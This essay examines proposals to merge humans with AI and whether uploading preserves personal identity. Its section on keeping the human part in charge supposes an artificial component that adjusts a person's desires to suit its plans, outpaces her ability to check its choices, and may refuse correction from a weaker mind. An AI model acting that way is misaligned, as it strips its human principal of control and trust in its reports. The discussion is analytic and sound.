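Philosophers have no agreed test for when two connected systems become one mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a mind can extend beyond the skull. In their example, a man with Alzheimer's disease writes addresses in a notebook that he always carries and trusts without question. They argued that the notebook does for him what memory does for other people, so it is part of his mind. By this standard, many people's phones are already part of their minds.

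Under a stricter test, a person and an AI might count as one mind if they shared information as fully as the two halves of a brain do. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the halves, so both can use the same information in time to make a single decision. Surgeons have sometimes cut these fibres to treat severe epilepsy, and in some experiments after the operation, each half responded only to what it had seen itself. Neuralink's implant has about a thousand electrodes, and nobody knows how many connections would be enough.

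People who promote merging often describe it as "seamless". OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announces the company's support for an interface start-up and promises that such devices will let anyone "seamlessly interact with AI". If that only means ease of use, some people already have it. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a summary of Neuralink's announcements, reports that participants begin by trying to move a hand, but within minutes can move the cursor where they want without thinking about the hand. A practised driver controls a car just as easily, but nobody thinks the driver and car are one mind. In a stronger sense, a seamless merger would leave a person unable to tell her own thoughts from the machine's.

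That kind of seamlessness may be undesirable. A decoder can pick up a word that someone considered and rejected, or an action she prepared and then cancelled. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, argues that a decoded signal becomes a person's own expression only when she selects, recognises and authorises it. This check takes time and attention, so an interface that includes it is not seamless. Without it, a machine could attribute things to her that she never meant to say.

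### Kurzweil's scenario

Ray Kurzweil, who describes the deepest degree of merging, expects people to connect their brains to computers in the 2030s, using nanorobots that enter the brain through its capillaries without surgery. These would link the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, to artificial layers of cortex running on remote computers. He argues that a larger neocortex gave our ancestors language and art, and that artificial layers would bring a similar gain with no skull to limit their size. He thinks human intelligence will have grown a millionfold by 2045.

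| Step | Kurzweil's date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Devices read intended movements and speech from the brain | Before the 2030s | Demonstrated in clinical trials |
| Devices write sensations into the brain | 2030s | Demonstrated for touch and crude vision |
| Nanorobots in the capillaries exchange signals with neurons throughout the cortex | 2030s | Not demonstrated |
| Artificial cortex on remote computers adds to a person's thinking | 2030s | Not demonstrated |
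| Human intelligence grows a millionfold | 2045 | Not demonstrated, and no agreed measure exists |

The company Synchron makes the closest device to Kurzweil's nanorobots, a small mesh of electrodes that surgeons thread into a large vein beside the motor cortex. The nanorobots would instead work inside capillaries, which are less than a hundredth of a millimetre wide. Each would need power, a way to send signals out of the head, and a shape that lets blood pass, and the brain would need a vast number of them.

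Even with perfect hardware, the artificial layers might not make anyone more intelligent. As the human neocortex grew, evolution also shaped how it develops and connects to the rest of the brain, and each child spends years learning to use it. Nobody knows how to make a brain use an added layer. A millionfold gain takes about 20 doublings, so someone who connected in 2035 would need one every six months to reach it by 2045.

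### Altman, Musk and their companies

In *The Merge* (2017), Sam Altman claimed that humans had begun merging with machines some years earlier, because phones direct what we do, social media feeds determine how we feel and search engines determine what we think. He thought the merge might continue with electrodes in our brains or simply with everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. He called it "probably our best-case scenario", because he expected conflict between any two species that both want to dominate the planet. In his view, humanity could either merge successfully or serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and fade away.

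His evidence that the merge has begun makes it look unappealing. He wanted "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", but his examples are programs that people rely on heavily and that capture their attention for someone else's profit instead of serving their own aims. He admitted that he had become extremely addicted to the internet and was angrier and unhappier as a result.

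Altman still expects humans to merge with AI, but gradually. He wrote in his 2025 essay on the singularity that "the merge happens slowly", as quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*.

Musk, who founded Neuralink in 2016, wants people to become "symbiotic with AI" and thinks that fingers are too slow to make this possible. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes him as saying, "We have a bandwidth problem." His argument assumes that people think much faster than their bodies can express, so that a direct link would let them communicate those thoughts faster.

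Altman co-founded a rival, Merge Labs, which announced $252 million in funding in January 2026. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* describes the company's plan to read the brain with ultrasound, which reaches several centimetres deep, while current electrodes reach only a few millimetres. The company also hopes to put proteins into neurons, presumably by gene therapy, to make their activity easier to detect. Its co-founder Alex Blania considers such a device as important as artificial general intelligence. He also says it will probably take many years, and most of the technology does not yet exist in a form doctors could use.

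Ultrasound usually detects neural activity indirectly, through the extra blood that flows to busy neurons. Zhang (2026), in *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*, puts the delay at one to two seconds, long enough for a speaker to say up to five words. The method resolves details about a tenth of a millimetre across, and a cube of brain that size contains about 70 neurons. Merge Labs' proteins are meant to improve on this. Zhang adds that systems that use ultrasound to both read and stimulate the brain are still proofs of concept.

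### What interfaces can do now

Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) reports that only about a hundred people worldwide have received an implanted interface in clinical trials. At least 21 of them have Neuralink's device. Musk had said Neuralink would start high-volume production in 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*. At the end of October, Tesla Mag still cited the company's January count of 21 and noted that no regulator had approved the device for sale.

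钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Neuralink showed some trial participants steering an electric wheelchair by thought. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes the system used in another trial, in which a participant at home typed 110 characters a minute by attempting finger movements and got 1.6 per cent of words wrong. Neuralink says its participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives the company's target as 140 words a minute, the pace of conversation.

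These speeds can be compared with ordinary typing and speech using Zheng and Meister's method, which counts five characters per word and one bit of information per character.

| Method | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted finger movements, home trial | 22 | 1.8 |
| Imagined finger movements, Neuralink | Up to 40 | 3.3 |
| Attempted speech, 2023 decoder | 62 | 5.2 |
| Skilled typist | 120 | 10 |
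| Neuralink's target | 140 | 11.7 |
| Spoken narration | 160 | 13 |

Neuralink's best result is in cursor control, where the company reports that one participant passed 10 bits a second in his first week. Able-bodied people transmit 8 to 10 with a mouse. A Stanford trial reached 3.7 bits a second in 2017, so if the tasks are comparable, speeds have roughly tripled in nine years. In 2024 Musk predicted that his company would beat the world record "by orders of magnitude", according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. So far, implants have brought some paralysed people up to normal speed, but nobody has gone far beyond it.

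Writing signals into the brain is less advanced. Stimulating the cortex has given the user of a robotic arm a sense of touch, which improved control, and other implants detect abnormal brain activity in epilepsy or Parkinson's disease and respond with electrical pulses. Relying on a 2020 review, Zheng and Meister judged retinal implants a failure because every recipient remained legally blind. But in a 2025 trial of a newer retinal implant, PRIMA, most participants who had lost their central vision could read letters or numbers again. Neuralink's implant for blind people was awaiting regulatory approval in January, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants*.

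All these devices deliver sensations or adjust brain activity, but none can write a fact, an argument or a skill into the brain. Jiang doubts that anyone could copy a pianist's skill into another person's brain, because the skill depends on the pianist's own hands, muscles and hearing as well as her neurons. Stimulation may help people learn faster, but they would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether a device could implant purely factual knowledge.

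### Ten bits a second

Musk's case for a faster link depends on how fast people think. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, enough to choose among 1,024 possibilities. They count only differences that matter to the task, so they ignore how hard a typist strikes a key.

In blindfold Rubik's cube competitions, players study a scrambled cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and a record-holder memorised one in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits a second. Competitors usually spend about as long studying the cube as turning it, so taking in the information is about as slow as acting on it, and slow fingers do not seem to explain the low rate. "The Musk illusion" is Zheng and Meister's name for the feeling that we have far more thoughts than we can express. They predict that Musk would communicate through an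 implant at about the speed of a telephone call.

The figure of 10 bits a second is a rough average. The paper's table ranges from about 5 in simple reaction tests to between 30 and 50 in recognising objects, and one study put speech at 39. Musk's argument requires a rate orders of magnitude higher than 10, so this variation does little to support it.

Angle makes a better objection in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, although he has an interest in the matter because his company, Paradromics, is developing a brain implant. He imagines a player who shoots a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each decision carries one bit, but the player also sees the animal, feels the ball and corrects his aim, and that experience is most of the fun. People who want to see or move again want this fuller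 experience, which needs a far faster connection. Angle also points out that a device may need many electrodes to find a few bits of intention, just as a camera needs many pixels to read a short licence plate.

These are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but they do not show that an implant would make a healthy person think or communicate much faster. Jiang notes that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so a faster inner stream of plans could exist, though nobody has found one. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist quoted in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, suspects that neural engineering may never get past the limit.

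The estimate also limits only how fast people choose, and a single choice can start hours of work by an AI. A ten-word instruction, for example, carries about 50 bits and takes five seconds to type. Healthy people can therefore get most of the benefit of AI through a keyboard. To gain much more from an implant, they would need one that does some of the thinking for them.

### Merging as a safety strategy

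Altman and Musk both present merging with AI as protection against superintelligence. This would work only if AI outmatches unaided humans, a joined system keeps human aims, and the technology arrives before superintelligence does.

A superintelligence would, by definition, outmatch unaided humans. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that people will struggle to keep their grasp on the world without an "accelerated fusion of man and machine", and that limits strict enough to avoid the problem would require unprecedented government surveillance. But people might still live well with a superintelligence if it were reliably benevolent, as the singularitarians hoped, and they would not face one if governments stopped its development.

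The interfaces needed for merging look likely to arrive too late. Neuralink took about eight years to implant a device in its first patient and, ten years after its founding, sells nothing. Avvenire's *Ecografie e ultrasuoni* (2026) reports that solid results from Merge Labs are realistically more than a decade away. Even Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029, before the interfaces that would let people keep up with it. AI may plausibly speed up Merge Labs' research, as OpenAI says it will, but doctors would still have to watch patients for years to learn whether an implant harms the brain. If building the interface quickly requires a superintelligence, merging would come too late to protect anyone from that superintelligence.

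A merged person would also have to compete with AI that has no human part. For some years after computers overtook the best chess players, a human and a computer together could beat a computer alone. Chess programs later became so strong that a human partner rarely added anything. If the same happened elsewhere, companies and armies would have a reason to leave out the slow human part. The conflict Altman described between two species would continue, with merged people on one side and independent machines on the other.

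He also assumes that the AI would cooperate. Hudson (2017) replied in *We're not in the merge* that the plan "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them". A machine that wanted this would already be fairly safe.

Merging might not protect everyone, either. Torres (2026), in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, is certain that technology billionaires would never let ordinary people join them. That is a prediction about motives, and Merge Labs says it wants as many people as possible to use its device. Cost is a stronger reason for concern. Core Memory estimates that the necessary gene therapy for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. If only a few people could merge, that would break Yudkowsky's rule that singularitarians must be willing to share the outcome, and it could create the amplified elite that Vinge feared.

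### What would keep the human part in charge

Suppose that the technology arrives in time, and that the biological and artificial parts of a merged mind start with equal capacity. The brain stays as it is while engineers double the artificial part every year. After n years, the brain's share of the whole is

1 / (1 + 2ⁿ).

After ten years this is 1/1,025, or about 0.1 per cent. Zheng and Meister put the doubling time of computing power at two years, so the same result would take twenty years.

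| Artificial part doubles every | Brain's share after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.1% | 0.0001% | About one trillionth |
| Year | 3% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Two years | 15% | 3% | 0.1% |

If the artificial part doubled its capacity every year, it would match the brain in about ten years, even if the brain began with a thousand times as much. Physical limits would eventually end this growth, but Kurzweil's millionfold gain would already leave the brain with about a millionth of the total capacity.

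The best reply to the share problem is that a small part can direct a large one. The hypothalamus takes up roughly 0.3 per cent of the brain's volume, yet it drives hunger, thirst and much of sexual behaviour, and much of the activity in the far larger cortex goes towards satisfying those drives. In a merged mind, the biological brain could supply the aims while the artificial part worked out how to achieve them, so the biological brain's small share of the computing would not matter.

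The comparison also shows how such an arrangement can fail, because the cortex can override the older drives, as when people diet or use contraception. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to fit the parts of the brain together, whereas engineers would have to give the artificial part a lasting goal of serving the biological one.

The person could not make up for a missing wish by checking the machine's work, because at 10 bits a second she could answer at most ten yes-or-no questions a second. If the artificial part made a million choices a second, she could approve at most one in 100,000. She would have to set general goals and trust the machine's reports on the rest, as the owner of a large company trusts its managers.

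Her approval would also mean less if the machine could change what she wants. Avvenire describes an experiment in which doctors gave patients with severe opioid addiction 20 minutes of ultrasound aimed at a part of the brain involved in reward. Their craving fell for up to 90 days. The treatment is welcome, but it shows that a device can alter a person's desires. If the artificial part of a merged mind adjusted her wishes to suit its plans, she would feel no conflict and might mistake the result for harmony.

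A person who merged with an AI could keep an off switch, which works well for an implant that only moves a cursor. But once the artificial part held her memories and did most of her reasoning, switching it off would be like severe brain damage, so she would become less willing to do it. The manufacturer might also control it. When the main makers of retinal implants went out of business, they left patients with unsupported hardware in their eyes. Someone who thinks with rented computers would be far more vulnerable to a company's failure.

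Gradual merging has one advantage over launching a separate superintelligence. A person could add one artificial part, live with it for a year and remove it if she disliked the result. But she would judge each new part with a mind altered by the earlier parts, so she might accept a long series of small changes to her goals that she would have refused at the start.

Merging with AI does not replace the work of making it safe, because the artificial part would have to accept correction from a much weaker mind. Yudkowsky's institute studied this problem in 2015 without finding a satisfactory answer. If researchers solved it, they could also build a safe AI outside the head, and nobody would need an implant for protection.

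People might still want to merge with AI to live longer. A merged person's brain would keep ageing and eventually die, unless medicine prevented it. Kurzweil's followers can answer that by then the brain would be doing so little of the thinking that its death would hardly interrupt the rest, provided that what remained was still the same person. But the brain's shrinking share of the thinking also makes merging a poor way to keep humans in control.

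## Whether the person would survive

Someone who hopes to outlive her body by uploading or merging needs to know whether the resulting mind would be conscious and whether it would be her. A mind could be conscious and resemble her perfectly and still be somebody else, as an identical twin is. In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit asked whether being strictly the same person matters if memories, character and intentions carry on.

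### Whether the result would be conscious

A being is conscious if it has experiences, such as seeing red or feeling pain. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) points out that nobody has a "consciousness meter", and that we don't seem able to work out what a brain's owner feels even from complete knowledge of its structure. Some philosophers think only living tissue can be conscious, while functionalists think any system with the right causal organisation can be. Chalmers leans towards functionalism, because although nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, nobody knows how neurons do it either.

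He supports this with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace a patient's neurons one at a time with devices that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, so the patient behaves and describes his experiences as before. His consciousness must either vanish suddenly, fade gradually or stay. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or part of one, would end a full mental life. If it faded, he would at some stage see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that colours were as vivid as ever, although nothing in him was malfunctioning. Chalmers finds both unlikely and concludes that consciousness would stay. He thinks simulating consciousness is like simulating a computer, which really computes, rather than like simulating a rainstorm, which is not wet.

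The argument's weak point is the patient's testimony. The devices guarantee that he will report no change, so his report is not evidence that nothing changed. Someone who thinks consciousness needs living tissue would expect his experiences to fade while his speech stayed the same. Chalmers accepts that this is logically possible but relies on it being hard to believe. He also assumes that a computer can reproduce everything a neuron does. He predicts that once people have friends with partly artificial brains who behave normally, few will doubt that those friends are conscious. He is probably right, but people would be just as convinced if their friends were not conscious.

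The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks researchers may eventually find out. In an interview with Horgan, in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, she mentions two tests for machine consciousness. In one, researchers would replace part of a volunteer's brain with a chip and ask whether any experience is missing. A reported loss would be useful evidence against the chip, but if the volunteer reports none, the chip might support consciousness or merely copy the signals that lead to speech.

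*Immortality through AI?* (Faruque, 2026) draws a different objection from Islamic philosophy, in which consciousness is the direct presence of the self to itself and exists before any particular thought. If this is right, no program that works by processing representations could be conscious. A functionalist would reply that the right organisation might produce this self-awareness too.

If the result is not conscious, nobody survives on any theory of identity. The rest of the argument assumes that it is.

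### Three views of identity

On the psychological view, a person continues as long as overlapping memories, character and intentions link each stage of her life to the next. Most transhumanists hold a version called patternism. In *Who am I + What am I*, Kurzweil (2023) compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The molecules change all the time, but the pattern can last for years.

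On the brain view, a person is a living organism, or the brain of one, and she dies when it dies, even if copies of her exist. People who believe instead that a person is a soul would have to ask whether the soul moves into the computer with the data, and they could not find out by experiment.

In More and Vita-More's anthology, the sociologist James Hughes explains Parfit's view that there is no deep fact about personal identity by comparing a person to a country. England has a history, a population and institutions, all of which change, and any exact date for its beginning would be arbitrary. Similarly, on Parfit's view, once we know how a person's body and mind have changed, there is nothing more to discover about whether she is "really" the same.

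Parfit's best-known argument concerns a divided brain. Suppose surgeons transplant half of a woman's brain into a new body and destroy the other half, and she wakes with her memories and character intact. Most people would say she survived, as some patients do after losing half their brain to surgery. Now suppose the surgeons transplant both halves into different bodies, and both people wake. They are two people, so they can't both be her, and there is no reason to pick one over the other. Strictly, then, she is neither. Yet her relation to each of them is as good as her relation to the one survivor in the first case, and it would be odd to say she died because both transplants worked. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity rather than strict identity.

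Philosophers are divided. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, of whom 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view and 17 per cent a biological one. The survey also asked about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere from new matter, which 38 per cent called survival and 31 per cent called death. Those who favoured a psychological view chose survival over death by 67 per cent to 22, while those who favoured a biological view chose death by 70 per cent to 12. The 2020 edition asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, and 54 per cent leaned towards death and 27 per cent towards survival. Some of the extra doubt is presumably about whether an emulation would be conscious, since the duplicating machine at least produces a living brain.

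### Five cases

| Case | Psychological view | Brain view | No deep fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scan destroys the brain | She survives | She dies | What matters continues |
| A scan leaves the original alive | Both have a claim to be her | Only the original is her | What matters continues in both |
| Devices replace the brain cell by cell | She survives | Disputed | What matters continues |
| AI extends her brain, and the biological part later dies | She survives if the artificial part holds enough of her mind | She dies | It continues to some degree |
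| Software builds a replica from messages and recordings | She dies, unless it recovers nearly all of her mind | She dies | A little of what matters continues |

On the psychological view, whether a person survives a destructive scan depends on which processes can maintain psychological continuity. If any reliable process can, a scanner is as good as a brain. Someone who accepts only the normal cause, a working brain that keeps its own memories, will agree with the brain view that the scan is fatal.

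Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of outliving the body, argues that a copy of a person is not that person. In his best-known example, from *This is your brain on neural implants* (Kurzweil, 2012), someone scans the reader's brain in her sleep and builds "You 2", a double with all her memories and a more durable body. The original is still alive in the morning, but her friends are happy with the double, and somebody asks whether they may dispose of her. She would refuse, and Kurzweil concludes that "You 2 is not you". According to Faruque, he reaches the same conclusion in his 2024 book. In the slides for a 2002 talk, *How Can We Possibly Tell If It's Conscious?* (The Kurzweil Library, 2002), he wrote that his own double's continued existence "does not represent immortality for me". In the 2012 essay, he reasons that if the double isn't him while he lives, killing him afterwards cannot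 turn it into him, so copying followed by destruction is "the end of me". He therefore rejects the method on which most uploading research is based.

Her refusal proves less than Kurzweil thinks, because by morning she and the double have had different experiences and each has a life of its own to lose. It doesn't show how she should have felt the night before, when both lives still lay ahead of her. Parfit would say she could have looked forward to both then.

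The closest-continuer theory is a compromise. It identifies a person with whichever later being is most closely connected to her, so she survives as the double only if the original is gone. This allows her to survive destructive uploading and still explains why Kurzweil's sleeper is not her double. But it means that a nurse who secretly kept the original brain alive in another room would change who the upload is, without touching the upload. Chalmers notes that many people find this dependence on outside facts unacceptable.

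If a person extends her brain with AI and the brain later dies, what remains depends on where her memories and attachments were. The artificial part might do 99.9 per cent of the merged mind's computing and still hold nothing of her childhood, sense of humour or love for her children. If those existed only in the brain, its death would leave something like an able assistant who had worked with her for years. Kurzweil's followers therefore can't infer from the brain's small share of the computing that its death would hardly matter. The artificial part would first have to take over what makes her who she is, and nobody knows how to move such things out of a living brain.

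The replica built from records is a much weaker copy than You 2, because nobody scans the brain. Kurzweil has tried to make one of his father, who died when Kurzweil was 22. ChannelNews' *Tech Expert Predicts Alarming Future Of AI* reports that he fed his father's letters, essays and musical compositions to an AI system to make a "replicant", and that he expects highly realistic recreations of people by the end of the decade. He has similar plans for himself. Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* reports that if Kurzweil dies too soon, he would leave instructions for future robots to sort through his belongings and scan his frozen body.

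The publisher's summary of *Virtually Human*, by the American entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt, describes a "mindfile" of posts, photographs and opinions as essentially a back-up copy of a mind, which special software could soon make conscious. The physicist Giulio Prisco, another contributor to More and Vita-More's anthology, thinks this approach is feasible in principle, but only if data could move from the brain to storage far faster than it can now.

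Prisco's doubt seems right. Suppose a woman leaves a million words of messages. By Zheng and Meister's method, they contain about five million bits, or what she expresses in about nine waking days at ten bits a second. Her messages may reveal more than nine average days would, because people write about what matters to them. The software would still have to fill in the rest with guesses based on what is typical of people of her time and background.

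Chalmers is more hopeful, because a superintelligence could combine the records with brain images, genes and knowledge of how human minds work. If it rebuilt Einstein almost exactly, an optimist could say that Einstein had woken from a long coma, while a pessimist would say that someone very like him had come into existence.

### Chalmers's argument from gradual replacement

Many people who would refuse a destructive scan would accept slow replacement. Chalmers tries to show that the second leads to the first. He imagines that surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that work in exactly the same way, so that after 100 months nothing biological is left. His argument has two premises:

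1. After each replacement, Dave is the same person as he was the month before.
2. If that is true of every month, Dave after 100 months is the same person as the original Dave.

The second premise follows from the logic of identity, because if a = b and b = c, then a = c. Anyone who rejects the first premise has to say that replacing some particular 1 per cent of the brain killed the person. Chalmers then makes the steps smaller, until each replaces a single neuron. If replacing one neuron could kill a person, the ordinary death of neurons might be killing people all the time without anyone noticing.

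Chalmers then speeds the process up. If Dave survives replacement over years, he would presumably survive it over hours, and then over minutes or seconds. To make the case stronger, Chalmers supposes that Dave stays awake throughout, with an unbroken stream of consciousness. At the limit, the surgeons replace the whole brain at once, which is destructive uploading. So if slow replacement preserves Dave, instant replacement probably does too.

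One reply is that identity may be vague, like the concept of a heap of sand, and that the mistake is to treat it as exact. Removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, but removing every grain destroys it. Dave might likewise survive to a slightly smaller degree each month until the original man was gone, without dying in any particular month. Chalmers finds it counterintuitive that survival could come in degrees, and asks why we should think Dave is slowly dying when his mind works as it always did.

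That question is a good challenge to someone who cares only about Dave's mind. It has less force against the brain view because, even at this slow pace, the living brain shrinks by one percentage point a month until none is left.

Kurzweil answers that this already happens naturally to everyone. He argues in his 2012 text that a neuron's component molecules turn over within a month, so that people are "completely replaced in a matter of months". This is an exaggeration, since most neurons keep the same DNA for life. More importantly, a living cell makes its own new parts from food, and they are of the same kind as the old ones. Someone can accept that a tree survives the replacement of its atoms but deny that it would survive having its wood replaced with plastic.

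Slow replacement doesn't fully avoid the problem of copies, either. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes imagined someone who saved every old plank as a ship was repaired, then put the planks back together. If Dave's surgeons kept each piece of tissue alive and later reassembled his brain, a second Dave would wake up, with the original neurons and a strong claim to be the man who first entered the clinic. The artificial Dave's claim to be the original would again depend on something that happened elsewhere, in this case whether the surgeons had rebuilt the old brain.

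Opponents of destructive uploading can also reject the last stage of Chalmers's argument. They can hold that the person survives through the intermediate brains, each partly old and partly new, and that an instant scan has no such intermediates. Chalmers considers this the pessimist's best reply. He thinks the best option for optimists is to treat copying as Parfit treated the divided brain. He has no settled view but leans towards optimism. He would hesitate before a destructive scan, but would gladly choose gradual uploading over an ever slower biological life.

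Chalmers had a more relaxed answer for people who die before gradual uploading exists. He told the science writer Carl Zimmer that each waking from sleep may be like the beginning of a new person, and that this is "what ordinary survival is". Zimmer (2011) reports in *Brain Cuttings* that Chalmers called this "the Buddhist view" and thought it implied that even reconstruction would be good enough. Sleep is a poor comparison because the same brain keeps working all night. A better comparison is with patients whose brain activity surgeons stop by cooling. They wake up as themselves, by their own account and everyone else's, so unbroken consciousness can't be necessary for survival. But these patients keep their brains, so the brain view explains their survival as easily as the psychological view does.

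### Schneider's case against uploading and merging

Schneider argues against patternism. In an extract from her 2019 book *Artificial You*, published in Nautilus, she retells a novel by Robert Sawyer in which Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He lies in the scanner looking forward to his new life, but when the doctor tells him he can come out, he realises he is still the man with the tumour. The company sends him to the Moon to die, and the android takes over his name and property.

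If having the same pattern made someone the same person, both would be Jake, but they are two people leading different lives. Schneider concludes that a pattern is not enough and suggests also requiring continuity in space and time. The man who left the laboratory for the Moon followed an unbroken path from Jake's birth, whereas the android would have had to jump instantly from one body to another. This requirement rules out uploading, because every upload makes such a jump. In a later interview with Nautilus, she called uploading "not a route to digital immortality but suicide".

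Another philosopher, Jonah Goldwater, argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that a mind can be uploaded only if it is an abstract object, like a novel, rather than a particular thing, like a single copy of the novel. A novel survives when one copy burns, and a person could likewise survive the loss of one instance. But there could then be as many instances of a person as there are copies of a book, and the leading theories of identity all treat a mind as a particular thing.

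Schneider's demand for an unbroken path doesn't rule out merging, since a woman who adds chips to her head never jumps from one place to another. Schneider (2008) makes a different argument about merging in *Future Minds*. She imagines a customer who buys an internet connection for her retina in 2025 and extra working memory soon after. By 2060, many small upgrades have made her posthuman, and by 2600 she is a superintelligence with almost no biological parts. Each purchase looked like an improvement. But if one of them removed something essential to her existence, somebody else has enjoyed the benefits since, and buying it knowingly would have been "tantamount to suicide". Futurism's *Scientist* reports that Schneider later warned that Neuralink's project could amount to "suicide for the human mind".

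Schneider's argument shows that patternists have no principled limit on how much a person can change and still survive. They say a person survives as long as her pattern does, but they also want to change the pattern beyond recognition. To show that merging kills, Schneider would have to say which properties a person cannot lose, and every adult has survived losing most of the thoughts and habits she had at four. Still, a buyer who can't tell which upgrade would end her life has good reason to be careful, and Schneider, who still calls herself a transhumanist, calls for caution more than a ban.

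Max More tried to supply the missing limit in his 1995 doctoral thesis on Parfit. In Hughes's summary, More thinks that values matter more than memories to most people's identity, and that someone survives a radical transformation if the result is consistent with her earlier values or fulfils them. People who value self-transformation can therefore change more than others and remain themselves, while people without strong values may lose their identity as they change.

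More's test would rule out some upgrades, such as one that turned a kind person cruel. But it makes survival suspiciously easy for transhumanists. A woman who wants above all to become something greater would survive almost anything, while her neighbour, who loves his life as it is, might not survive the same operation. The test also seems wrong about ordinary cases, since a man who loses his faith at forty may reject everything he lived for and still be the same person.

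The philosopher Mark Walker instead relies on gradual change. If adding too many neurons at once would end a person, she can add a few at a time. He argues that she has no right to become posthuman overnight but could claim a right to a series of small changes that lead there. His argument reuses Chalmers's first premise in a harder case. Dave's mind never changed because his circuits worked exactly like his neurons, but Walker's patient changes a little with every step, and the changes can add up.

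Hughes answers Schneider by denying that there is a self to lose. He thinks neuroscience has shown that the feeling of being a continuous self is a useful fiction created by the brain. He expects this fiction to become harder to maintain as people live much longer, share memories and deliberately change their desires. He also expects that liberal societies will eventually need laws that don't assume personal identity, although he can't say what those laws would look like. Until then, he thinks it might be best for everyone to keep acting as if the self were real.

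If Hughes is right, there is no lasting self for the upgrades to kill or save, so Schneider's customer need not fear dying from them. The hope of cognitive immortality then becomes a hope that some future mind will remember this life and care about similar things, which a person's children or books could partly fulfil. Few immortalists would welcome Parfit's conclusion that, since our ties to our later selves weaken with time, we may have as much reason to care about everyone who will be eighty as about ourselves at eighty.

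### How long "immortality" would last

Even a person who survives uploading is not immortal if anything can still destroy her for good. If the yearly risk of losing every copy from which anyone could restore her stays constant at p, she can expect to last 1/p years on average. At a risk of 0.1 per cent, that average is 1,000 years. Her chance of lasting 10,000 years is then about 1 in 22,000, and her chance of lasting forever is zero.

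To have any chance of lasting forever, she needs the risk to keep falling. Her chance of surviving every year up to year n is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

which for small risks is close to e^−(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ). This stays above zero as the years go on only if the sum in the exponent stays finite. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent during the first century and halves with each new century. The risks add up to 0.1 over the first hundred years, 0.05 over the next hundred, then 0.025, and so on. The total never exceeds 0.2, so her chance of never being lost is e^−0.2, or about 82 per cent.

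| Yearly risk | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 0.004% | Practically zero | Zero |
| Always 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% | Zero |
| 0.1%, then a half, a third, a quarter of that in later centuries | 75% | 60% | Zero |
| 0.1%, halving every century | 82% | 82% | 82% |

A risk can shrink towards zero and still make loss certain in the end. This happens in the table's third row, because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit. Half of the people facing that risk would be gone after about 57,000 years.

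For the 82 per cent figure to hold, the yearly risk would have to fall to about one in a million after 1,000 years and about one in a billion after 2,000. The risk of a war or a fault in shared software may be far higher than that. Engineers also could not keep halving the risk forever, because the reachable universe will eventually run out of usable energy. More than half of the people ever lost would be lost in the first century, while the technology was still new.

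Copies protect only against accidents that destroy one copy at a time. According to Faruque, Kurzweil claimed in 1999 that immortality will be a matter of making frequent backups. Suppose a woman keeps two copies, each with a 1 per cent chance of destruction in any year, and replaces one whenever it fails. If the accidents are independent, she loses both in the same year once in 10,000 years on average. But if a single event, such as a computer virus, also has a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of destroying all copies, her expected life drops to about 900 years, and a thousand more copies with the same weakness would raise it only to 1,000.

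Backups also raise the problem of You 2 again. If a copy that exists alongside Kurzweil is not Kurzweil, it is hard to see why a copy started from a backup after his death would be. He can count on backups to save him only if he gives up his conclusion about You 2. Parfit's followers can rely on backups more consistently, since a restored copy continues everything that matters to them except the days since the last backup.

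### Who runs the hardware

An uploaded person would need somebody to supply electricity, replace worn parts and keep out intruders. Whoever did this could pause her, slow her down, copy her without asking, change her desires or delete her. If each year brought a 2 per cent chance that her host would fail and nobody would take over, she would last 50 years on average, however good her backups were. Robin Hanson forecasts low wages for emulated workers, which would leave most uploads without savings to pay a new host.

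The law could protect an upload by treating her as a person rather than as her host's property. Kurzweil expects machines that seem conscious to win rights, probably through the courts. An upload would have to win them too, after a procedure that today's law would record as her death. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider (2019) worries that AI companies will decide the shape of the mind, a decision she thinks individuals and their cultures should make.

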